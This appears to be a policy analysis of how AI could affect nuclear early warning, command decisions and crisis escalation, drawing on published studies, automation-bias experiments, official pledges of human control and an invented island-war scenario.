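Satellites have recorded a great many missile tests and space launches, and a model that only has to recognise a rocket can learn from them. The common objection that developers have almost no data on nuclear war from which to train a model therefore has less force at this step. Agahi distinguishes detecting launches, which AI may be good at, from deciding whether a launch is a threat, which takes knowledge of the political and military situation.

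Rare errors are a more serious problem. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, note that tests measure a system's average accuracy and can't predict its response to a particular signal. Even the average is hard to establish. If a system makes no errors in n trials, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. If a model had handled all 1,152 of those Cold War alarms correctly, its users could conclude only that it got fewer than about one in 380 wrong. With nearly three alarms a week, that would still allow an error every two or three years. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million would take about three million error-free trials, and simulated trials would help only as far as they resembled real conditions.

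AI may also make errors that people would not. Amoroso and colleagues cite research on trained models that misread inputs people recognise easily. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that an image model can confidently report objects that are not there. An enemy may also try to deceive the sensors or corrupt the data.

### Combining the sensors in one model

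The American two-source rule (dual phenomenology) and sensor fusion use the same data for different purposes. Richter and Tom (2026) explain in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps the system working when a sensor fails, and speeds up detection. The two-source rule gives up some of these advantages so that officers have a second, distinct way of knowing that a missile is in the air. A model that combines all the data into a single verdict makes it harder to trace a detection back to the satellite or the radar, and operators short of time may accept a confident verdict without checking whether both detected something.

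A small calculation, with numbers chosen only for illustration, gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that a satellite system and a radar system each give a false report on one occasion in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together on

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

of occasions, or once in a million. Now suppose that one model interprets both, and that as a result 1 per cent of errors have a cause that affects both systems at once. The shared errors occur at a rate of 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, and the remaining independent errors coincide at a rate of 0.00099 × 0.00099, or about 0.000001. The sum is about 0.000011, so joint errors have become about eleven times as common.

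Fusion might also make each system more accurate, but only a large improvement would offset the rise in joint errors. If the model halved each system's error rate, joint errors would still be about five times as common as at the start. Each system's error rate would have to fall to about a tenth of its original level to bring the joint rate back to one in a million.

No real pair of warning systems is completely independent, so this example starts from an optimistic assumption. The 1979 training tape imitated a whole attack without any AI. A trained model adds a shared cause of error that is harder to find, because the fault may be an unnoticed pattern in its training data. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, adds that analysts and policymakers often see only the fused output and don't know which data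 produced it.

The Defense Innovation Unit's call partly addresses this by requiring bidders to show where the data behind each output came from. An officer could then confirm that both satellite and radar data went into a verdict, but not that the two agreed independently. A strong satellite signal might lead the model to treat a faint radar echo as a missile when it would otherwise have dismissed the echo as noise.

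Richter and Tom describe two arrangements that would keep the check. Engineers can give each type of sensor its own algorithm, or commanders can treat the fused result as advice and compare the sensors separately before they report to leaders. They looked for signs of either arrangement in China and found few. They think China probably has no firm two-source rule, although it has built the satellites and radars it would need for one. Chinese military engineers have published several studies on fusing sensor data to recognise missiles, some using machine learning. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed attacks.

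This evidence is a better guide to research priorities than to procedure. Engineers tend to write about technical problems, and any rule about how many sensors must agree before a Chinese launch would probably be secret. Richter and Tom themselves say that it is difficult to judge with high confidence.

### Working out what kind of attack it is

Once officers believe that missiles are coming, they need to know how many there are, who fired them and where they will land. Ordinary software already does much of this attack characterisation. Saltini and colleagues describe programs that calculate each missile's path, impact point and time of arrival and compare the results with intelligence databases. They expect AI to help tell warheads from decoys. Existing tools struggle to separate objects that fly close together. The Defense Innovation Unit wants tools that do this better and that attribute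 an event to a particular country or weapon faster.

The benefit to a leader could be large. A president who knows that only two missiles are coming, or that they are heading for another country, has a strong reason to wait.

The lack of real attacks matters much more here than in recognising a rocket. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test a model on simulated ones, and the Pentagon's call favours bidders who can generate synthetic data. A simulated attack reflects what its designers expect an enemy to do. A model trained on it may misjudge an attack they didn't imagine, or a harmless event that resembles one they simulated. It would presumably also be very likely to mistake a tape like the one in 1979 for a real attack, because an exercise tape resembles its training data.

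Confidence scores have the same weakness. A score of 90 per cent is accurate if about nine in ten alerts with that score are correct. Engineers can check this for the claim "this is a missile", because they learn afterwards whether there was one, but not for the claim "this is a nuclear attack". Every alert of that second kind has so far been false, so a high score would have to come from simulations or someone's assumptions.

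Sensor data sometimes lack the information needed to assess an attack. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert's argument that, once a Tomahawk cruise missile is in the air, it is virtually impossible to tell whether its warhead is nuclear. Cruise missiles also give off far less heat than ballistic missiles, which makes it hard to confirm a radar detection by satellite. A model could still score how likely the warhead is to be nuclear, but the score would reflect its training data and any other information it had about the crisis.

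An officer who doubts the model's assessment has only minutes to find out how the model reached it. Saltini wrote in February 2025 that no technique could make a large model interpretable without reducing its performance. Research may change that, but the explanation would still have to be short enough to read and simple enough to test during a missile's flight.

People may also reject a correct verdict from a machine. In a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, players trusted human advisers more than machines. That would have protected them from a false alarm by the software, but they would also have lost the benefit when the software correctly dismissed one. Wehsener and colleagues thought that greater familiarity might reduce the distrust, which would make the opposite problem, automation bias, more likely.

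### Forecasting an attack from intelligence

Strategic warning here means a forecast that an enemy is preparing to attack, made from intelligence hours or days in advance. Saltini and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, to include the satellites and radars that detect a launch. AI could learn what an opponent's forces normally do and flag departures from it. Wehsener and colleagues suggest that this might reveal that a state was deploying nuclear weapons or getting ready to invade a neighbour. Saltini adds that AI could analyse satellite images for signs of launch preparations.

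A good forecast of an attack would give leaders far more time than any improvement in radar software. Before any missile was launched, they could telephone the other government, look for more evidence or move their own forces out of danger. But unusual activity can have many causes. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, observes that AI can flag anomalies in seconds, while judging an opponent's intentions is much harder to speed up.

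Because preparations for an attack are rare, the forecast is less informative than its accuracy suggests. Suppose, again only for illustration, that software flags 99 per cent of real preparations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary weeks. If an enemy prepares an attack in one week out of 10,000, only about one flag in a hundred is correct. In a crisis, the chance of real preparations might rise to one week in a hundred. Half of the flags would then be correct, if the software still wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the other weeks.

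The error rate that users know from peacetime experience would probably not hold in a crisis. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, an opponent who has no plan to attack may still raise alert levels, move launchers and change radio traffic, so the software could easily produce more false flags. If it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of weeks, only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct.

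A mistaken forecast could also weaken the checks on a later alarm. Blair reported that NORAD could issue a high-confidence warning if any two of satellites, radar and strategic intelligence indicated an attack. If that rule still applied and an AI system supplied the intelligence estimate, a false forecast and one faulty sensor would be enough. The forecast might persist for days, and a false alarm from satellites or radar at any point in that time could satisfy the rule. If the same model also interpreted the sensor data, its forecast might affect how it read an ambiguous signal, and officers would have even less independent evidence than the rule was meant to ensure.

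### Does AI give leaders more time?

Messmer argues that an AI system could recognise patterns faster than people, which would give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Su, Wan and colleagues accept that this is possible in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), and Richter and Tom report that several Chinese analysts expect it.

How much time AI could save depends on whether the attack is real. In Marsh's timings, the software's label and the commander's assessment together took about a minute, so instant software could have saved no more than that. Most of the delay was the wait of three to seven minutes for radar, and no analysis of satellite data can make a missile visible to radar sooner. A more promising use of AI is to dismiss false alarms quickly, so that fewer are unresolved when a leader has to decide.

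In the 2013 model, the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline is exp(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average time to resolve an alarm. This table uses illustrative values of w and y to show the rough size of this effect. The last column assumes 144 alarms a year, which is close to the Cold War rate.

| Case | Decision time (minutes) | Average time to resolve (minutes) | Alarms still unresolved | How often |
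|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 2 | 0.7% | About once a year |
| AI halves the time to resolve | 10 | 1 | 0.005% | Once in about 150 years |
| Same, but decision time falls by 3 minutes | 7 | 1 | 0.09% | Once in about 8 years |
| Same, but decision time falls by half | 5 | 1 | 0.7% | About once a year |

Halving the time to resolve an alarm cuts the number of unresolved alarms about 150-fold. Halving the decision time as well cancels this gain, because the result depends only on the ratio of the two times. A smaller cut in decision time cancels only part of the gain, as in the third case.

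Amoroso and colleagues call the promise of extra time an illusion, and their reason holds even if nobody shortens the deadline. Even a very accurate system will occasionally be wrong, and an error could lead to nuclear war, so people have to check its output, which takes time. In the table's terms, if AI saved a minute and the checks took a minute, the average would be back at two minutes. This is a good objection to a fused verdict or an opaque judgement about the type of attack, because officers would have to work out what it was based on before they could test it. The objection is weaker where a quick independent check exists. For example, officers who receive a satellite alert have to wait for radar anyway, so checking the alert against radar adds no delay.

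The other argument against the promise is that armed forces will use the time they gain to act sooner. Their stated aims support this argument. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that the nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI to make better and faster decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* quotes the Pentagon's phrase for the goal, "decision advantage", and predicts that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement. Elise Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to be decisive. Richter and Tom report that an official Chinese publication praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

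Amoroso and colleagues discuss press investigations of Israel's use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, where software reportedly outpaced the people who had to approve its results. Anonymous military sources said that the number of targets had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each target. If the sources are right, commanders used the time saved to carry out more strikes rather than to give officers more time for review.

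Applying this to nuclear warning needs care because commanders in Gaza could always ask for another target, whereas an officer assessing a missile alarm must answer one question within the missile's flight time. Some of the demand for speed is also defensive. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the new software with the shortage of interceptors, which forces crews to decide quickly when to fire them. Getting a picture of an attack sooner can help these crews without pressing the president to decide faster.

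But a government's choice of policy can shorten the time available for a nuclear decision. If better warning persuades a state to launch before incoming warheads land, rather than retaliate later as it had planned, its leaders' time to decide shrinks from hours or days to minutes. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind in AI could push a state towards launch on warning or launch under attack. China may be moving in this direction. According to Richter and Tom, the Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China's new radars and satellites would enable it to fire back before an American first strike detonated. How much AI contributes to those systems is unknown, and the sensors alone might have been enough to prompt the change. If leaders make that change, software that resolves alarms in one minute rather than two would recover only a small part of the time they gave up.

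The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that AI in early detection could shorten the time for decisions as states hurry to automate, and urges governments to use it to create time instead. The advice makes sense because even a modest gain in speed is valuable if the deadline stays the same. To follow the advice, a government would need to decide in advance who gets the saved minutes. The speed target in the Pentagon's call is the number of seconds between data arriving and being displayed, so a system could meet it whether the president ended up with more time or less.

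## What could AI change when a leader decides and the order is carried out?

After a missile warning, staff brief the president and set out options, and he consults advisers and chooses what to do. Officers check that his order is genuine and send it to the forces, and crews carry it out. Later, someone must decide when to stop. AI could do part of the work at nearly all of these steps.

### The steps after the warning

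Serving American officers have talked publicly about using AI for options and transmission. Most of the other entries in this table are inferences about what the technology could do.

| Step | What AI could do | What a person can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Merge many reports into one summary | Whether the separate sensors agree, if someone can still see them |
| Options | Draft and rank responses | Whether the listed options make sense; missing ones are hard to notice |
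| Consultation | Supply advisers with facts and forecasts | Whether any adviser has another source |
| Decision | Recommend an option | The recommendation against the president's own judgement |
| Authentication | Little that ordinary code-checking doesn't already do | Whether the order came from someone entitled to give it |
| Transmission | Choose the fastest and safest route | The content of the message, but hardly the route |
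| Execution | Assign targets or steer weapons under a general order | Whether the order is valid, but not whether the facts behind it are true |
| Termination | Estimate what the strikes have destroyed | Very little if sensors and communications have failed |

*How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that once the president had told General Cotton what he wanted, Cotton would like to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Cotton wanted AI to speed up intelligence work and keep track of the state of his forces, but he ruled out letting a machine decide.

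A president facing incoming missiles has about 15 minutes at best, so he has to choose from plans that staff finished long before. Cotton's time saving matters more in a slower crisis, but a planner might also notice during those two hours that an option would spread fallout over an ally. Faster drafting is a clear benefit if staff still get time to review the result.

Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that software could advise a president to drop targets that don't serve his aim or that other weapons have already destroyed. A president can question the options that software lists, but he may not think to ask about one it left out, such as waiting or calling the other leader.

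Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and silo missiles, proposed using AI to find the fastest and most secure transmission path from the president to the forces. He said signals would be going in a hundred directions and a human operator couldn't tell which paths an enemy had compromised.

If the routing software altered a message, the crew's code check should expose the change. If it chose a dead link, copies sent by other routes could still arrive. It would be worse if the software sent every copy through the same compromised link, because by Neuman's own account no operator could spot the mistake.

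Authentication can't stop an inadvertent launch, because the president's codes are correct even when the alarm is false. The crew in the silo has no information about the warning and no way to test it.

Vaddi said that no American nuclear delivery system can currently choose and attack targets by itself. Looking decades ahead, he imagined a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and hit their targets without further approval. One human decision would cover many later decisions by machines. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and nuclear policy at the White House, expects that leaders would delegate decisions after the first nuclear use and that AI might make some of them, possibly including decisions about further nuclear strikes.

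The information leaders need to end a nuclear war could be even harder to check than the information they need to start one. They would need to know which targets had been destroyed and who on the other side could still order a ceasefire. Vaddi points out that a weapon aimed at one target may also destroy its neighbour, which complicates the count of destroyed targets. Software might keep a better tally than exhausted staff, but the staff would have few working sensors left to check it.

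### How readily people follow a machine's bad advice

Many of these checks depend on a person noticing that the software is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how well people do this, using 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or enemy.

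After five practice rounds, participants did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave a first answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI system or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. If the same pattern holds for leaders, the risk is greatest with a president who has used AI enough to feel comfortable with it but has never learned how it fails.

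In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

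Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. The rate must be higher among people whose first answer was correct, since only they could switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so taken literally, the figure would mean that people rejected almost all the correct advice they received. It probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it is poor evidence that people distrust AI.

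The cadets' results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues can't prove that military training explains them, because the two surveys took place three years apart. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the software has raised no alert.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but a similar assurance about an attack assessment would rest on simulations.

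Improving the software doesn't necessarily make people better at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people fail to catch mistakes more often when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn say that the organisation's habit of relying on the automatic settings played a part. Rejecting correct information from a system can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after, by Kahn and colleagues' account, they rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

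### A human in the loop with only the machine's account

In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the identifying features. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their count because participants couldn't tell by looking whether the advice was right. A president who receives a single merged assessment is in a similar position, however carefully he thinks.

Suppose the president asks three advisers whether an attack is real. If each has a separate source and an even chance of spotting a false report, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they have all read only the same AI-written summary, and the error doesn't show in it, they will all miss it every time. In June 1980, officers recognised the false alarm partly because their command posts were showing different attacks. If every post had shown the same picture, the officers would not have had that clue.

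Neuman's argument for human control has the same problem. He said a human had to be in the loop because, if the data were corrupted, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output was sound. But a person who can't detect corrupted data can't correct it either. To be useful at that step, the person needs information that didn't come through the same system.

Soviet leaders had a cruder version of this problem in the early 1980s. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. People remained in charge, but Soviet officials gave the program mainly data that fitted their existing belief that the United States was aggressive, so its estimates reflected their own fears. According to an American intelligence review that the paper cites, this bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear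 forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

The phrase "human in the loop" used to imply more checking than it does now. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) explains that it has historically meant a person who verifies and analyses what the command system reports and also makes the launch decision. The association recommends keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, with a person carrying the result from one to the other. This would stop a software fault from directly triggering a launch, but it would stop a false report only if that person had another way to check it.

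### Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, largely matches Barrett's third fault tree as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it. Once switched on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion. It passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker only if its link to the leadership was down.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the middle of the process differently, saying that the system notified the General Staff and waited for a response. If none came, it passed authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the launch order. A General Staff that was alive but slow to answer might lose control in this version, whereas it would keep control in the first.

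Schwartz and Horowitz write that the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, while *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats its deployment as an open question. Both describe it as leaving the final decision to a person. Neither the sensing nor the handover needed machine learning, so Perimeter is a precedent for automating the steps around a launch decision, but a weaker one for letting AI make that decision.

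McGuire thinks Russia has more use for such a system because its leaders don't trust their own people to carry out a launch order. But Perimeter relies on an officer in a bunker, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Russia more likely built it because its leaders feared a strike that would kill them.

### The argument for automated retaliation

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own AI-based system. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave less time to respond, and a surprise attack could destroy the command system before the president gave an order. If the enemy knew that retaliation would follow anyway, it would have less reason to attack. Leaders might also feel less pressure to launch on warning, as Barrett suggested of Perimeter.

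The argument for removing the leader from the first decision is weakest for countries that have plans for replacing a dead president and submarines that can survive an attack. McGuire says that the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders, and that the drawback of keeping the first decision with the president is a few very stressful minutes. Removing him would add a large risk for little benefit. A state with a small arsenal and one vulnerable command centre might judge this differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that the less confident states are in their ability to retaliate, the more likely they are to use AI dangerously, although it notes that the evidence is still thin.

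The danger of an automated system depends heavily on what triggers it. A false radar track could not set off a system that waited for nuclear explosions, although a terrorist bomb might. A system that acted on missile warnings could launch in response to any false alarm like the ones people caught in the past.

An enemy might also attack the software. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which some groups of players could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. If real leaders behaved similarly, a flaw in an automated retaliation system could encourage the first strike it was meant to deter.

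### Would an automated threat work better?

A state might also automate launches to win a confrontation that it started. A nuclear-armed opponent may doubt a threat to launch, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a confrontation to two drivers speeding towards each other, where the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that giving a computer control of a launch could have a similar effect.

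An experiment in Britain tested the idea with a story set in 2030. Russia invades Estonia, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. All participants first read a vague version of the warning, then one in which Russia would immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed that line. In one form of this threat, Putin kept control of the launch, while in the other, an AI system would fire automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. In the story, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

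The first study had 800 members of the public, and about half read each form of the explicit threat. The second had about 1,060 and used milder wording, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. In the third, 117 members of parliament read both forms in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
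|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross Russia's line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significant | Lower; support fell by about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

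The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down from a machine.

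The effect on the MPs was also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. A backbencher filling in a survey is under much less pressure than a prime minister in a crisis. Public opinion could still matter, since a government may find it easier to back down if voters want it to.

The story also removed the hardest part of making the threat: proving that the system exists. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a state would be unlikely to show anyone its code and would have good reason to bluff. They think an opponent might back down even if it only thought the claim could be true. But a state that could get this benefit by bluffing would have less reason to build the system.

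If a state built such a system, the risk of accidental nuclear war would add to the danger of the threat itself. In the experiment's scenario, a sensor report leads straight to a launch, with no briefing, consultation or decision in between, so a mistaken report of a NATO aircraft would be enough to start a nuclear war.

### Would any government hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no state will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The main reason it gives is that political leaders don't want to give up the most important decision they could ever make. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. The article also points to the lack of training data, the risk that opponents would manipulate a system's inputs,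 and American law, which calls for a human in the loop. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

The political argument is strong for a leader who expects to be alive and in control, but weaker for one who fears he will be dead when the decision has to be made, because an automated system would not take any control from him then. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a leader who is losing a conventional war might see an automated threat as a last gamble. The Chinese requests are only modest evidence, since a military would probably leave its most sensitive nuclear projects off any list that outsiders could study.

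AI Frontiers also argues that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear war because the targets are large and mostly chosen in advance. That is true of cities and silos, but Vaddi notes that American strategy also threatens an opponent's nuclear forces. He gives the example of a mobile launcher somewhere in a forest, and armed forces want AI for that kind of search.

The prediction that leaders won't formally delegate a launch may well be right, but AI could still be used in most of the steps in the first table. AI Frontiers says that leaders wouldn't blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. The harder case is a leader whose judgement is based on the machine's output. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of interpreting large streams of data.

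### What governments have promised

McGuire recalls that when he proposed an American pledge in 2021, defence officials thought it odd, because nobody would want AI to make nuclear decisions. The pledge still went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of US nuclear policy. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects the wording of most of the later statements. The table shows which steps each statement covers on a plain reading.

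| Statement | Key wording | Briefing and options | Decision | Transmission and execution | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | A human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use | If critical | Yes | If critical | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" for the same kinds of action | If critical | Yes | If critical | Not named |
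| United States and China, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No | No |
| US law, 2024 | "Positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Russia, May 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not named | Implied | Not named | Not named |
| United States, 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

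The broadest pledges let governments decide which actions are "critical". An officer who approves an assessment fused from sensor data without seeing the data could count as a human in the loop for informing the president. The 2026 American wording drops "critical" but also "all actions", so one person somewhere in the briefing process might be enough to satisfy it.

The US–China statement is the narrowest. Vaddi, whose government spent about two years seeking it, described it as only the same sentence in both countries' accounts of a meeting, not an agreement. Either country could automate its warning assessments, its list of options and the transmission of orders without breaking it, although US policy is stricter.

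The American law covers the steps after the decision more clearly. Vaddi thinks its wording could require a person at each later stage, such as a regional commander who receives delegated authority. That reading would rule out the scenario McGuire describes, in which AI makes further launch decisions once a war has begun. But Congress also encouraged the Pentagon to use AI for combining sensor data and intelligence, the work that determines what a president believes is happening.

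The Russian and American statements of 2026 are national reports to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ended without an agreed outcome. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution urging nuclear-armed states to publish and put into practice policies that keep AI-enabled command systems under human control and prevent those systems from starting a decision on nuclear use by themselves. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel have not joined any of the pledges in the table.

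The first draft of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI repeated the promise of human control over nuclear use, but the published version that about 60 countries have endorsed leaves it out.

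## How does a conventional crisis break down into decisions, and where does machine speed matter?

The pledges of human control cover decisions about nuclear weapons, but not software that picks conventional targets or steers drones. Yet *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) describes a growing consensus that nuclear use is most likely to result from the escalation of a local or regional war. A leader in such a war may have days to decide, rather than the minutes available after a missile warning.

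### Five decisions on the way to nuclear war

Durkalec and colleagues wrote their study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps design American nuclear weapons. They list five decisions that a leader may have to make in an escalating war with a nuclear-armed rival:

1. Whether to bring nuclear weapons into the crisis by sending signals, such as threats, exercises or a higher alert level, or by answering the other side's signals.
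2. Whether to use nuclear weapons first, in a limited way.
3. Whether to respond to an enemy's limited use, and how.
4. Whether to widen the attacks, perhaps with dozens of nuclear explosives.
5. Whether to go to all-out nuclear war.

Each decision involves many steps. Before a leader raises the alert level, for example, analysts report on the enemy's forces and staff draft options, and afterwards crews carry out the order. At each decision, the leader can choose restraint.

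Technology could affect the conditions in which a leader makes these decisions in three ways, and each could help or harm.

| What technology affects | How it could help | How it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the situation | Faster and more accurate information about enemy forces and damage | Too much information, contradictory findings, hacked or faked data |
| Deliberating | More options to compare, and easier consultation with allies | Fast enemy weapons leave less time, and leaders may trust software that they don't understand |
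| Managing forces | Communications that keep working after an attack | Cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons cut leaders off from their forces |

The intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the leader's own staff could produce contradictory findings because each uses different software and data. Durkalec and colleagues worry that this would cause confusion and paralysis. But contradictions could also protect a leader, since in June 1980 differences between the command posts' displays helped officers recognise a false alarm.

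The study considers AI together with hypersonic missiles, space weapons and quantum sensors because armed forces would use them in combination, which makes it hard to say how much of an effect comes from AI. The study also doesn't estimate how large the effects are. An analyst can use the framework to decide what to ask about each decision, but not to predict whether new technology will make nuclear use more likely overall.

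### An illustrative war over an island

The scenario in this part is invented. Two nuclear-armed states, Blue and Red, dispute an island that Blue has promised to defend, and Red blockades it. Red's mobile launchers can fire missiles with conventional or nuclear warheads. Red's missile-warning satellites share a ground station with the satellites its conventional forces use.

On day 1, several Red drones fly close to a Blue destroyer. The captain might have radioed a warning and waited, but the ship's defences are on an automatic setting and open fire within seconds. The surviving drones fire back, as their software allows. Fighting has started although neither leader ordered it. Automation has removed the captain's chance to warn and wait, but the risk isn't clearly specific to AI, since older automatic weapons could do the same.

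On day 2, Red's commanders move their launchers out of garrison to protect them from air strikes. Blue uses a language model to summarise its intelligence, and the model was trained mostly on reports from peacetime, when such movements accompanied nuclear exercises. Its summary describes Red's launcher movements as nuclear preparations. Blue's leader, who reads only the summary, has to decide whether to bring nuclear weapons into the crisis, and he puts his bombers on alert.

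Durkalec and colleagues note that armed forces may raise their readiness early in a crisis as a matter of routine, which an opponent can mistake for a deliberate signal. An experienced analyst might have suggested this explanation for Red's launchers, but the summary saved time by leaving out the step at which the analyst could have done so. Blue's own signal may also fail. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to the study, Soviet leaders noticed the American nuclear alert but seem to have been more impressed by the general mobilisation around the Caribbean.

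On day 3, Blue starts bombing Red's forces. Its targeting software takes an hour to produce a list that would have taken staff several days, and officers approve the targets in batches. The list includes the mobile launchers because some of them are firing conventional missiles at Blue's ships. Meanwhile, an automated cyber tool that Blue sent to disable Red's air defences gets into the shared ground station and shuts it down, so Red can no longer receive missile warnings from its satellites.

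Red's leader is now losing the weapons that he would need for retaliation. Suppose he started with 60 launchers and thinks he needs 20. If losses are steady, the number of days before he reaches his minimum is

(launchers left − launchers needed) ÷ launchers lost per day

If Blue destroys two launchers a day, he has 20 days. If AI-assisted searching and planning raises the losses to ten a day, he has four. If damaged communications also delay the news by two days, he has only two days left when he learns about the losses. He may feel he has even less time, because he can't rule out a much larger attack tomorrow.

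His staff's decision-support software ranks a limited nuclear strike as the best way to avoid defeat. Durkalec and colleagues warn that software offering a convincing way out could strongly influence a leader in this position. They also note that people seem to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. On day 5, Red explodes one small nuclear weapon near Blue's ships.

Of the four kinds of launch, this is a deliberate one. Red's leader is right that Blue is destroying his nuclear forces, although he may be wrong about Blue's reasons. Blue's targeting software has worked as its users intended, but Blue has crossed an opponent's threshold without expecting to, which SIPRI calls inadvertent escalation.

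Blue's leader now has to decide how to respond. He could order a similar nuclear strike or a much larger one, respond with other weapons, or continue the conventional war. AI could help by estimating the damage and working out whether Red meant to hit the ships or only to frighten Blue. Durkalec and colleagues expect a leader's trust in such software to depend on his experience with it earlier in the war. But the software may have correctly assessed the damage to hundreds of bombed bridges without ever having assessed a nuclear explosion.

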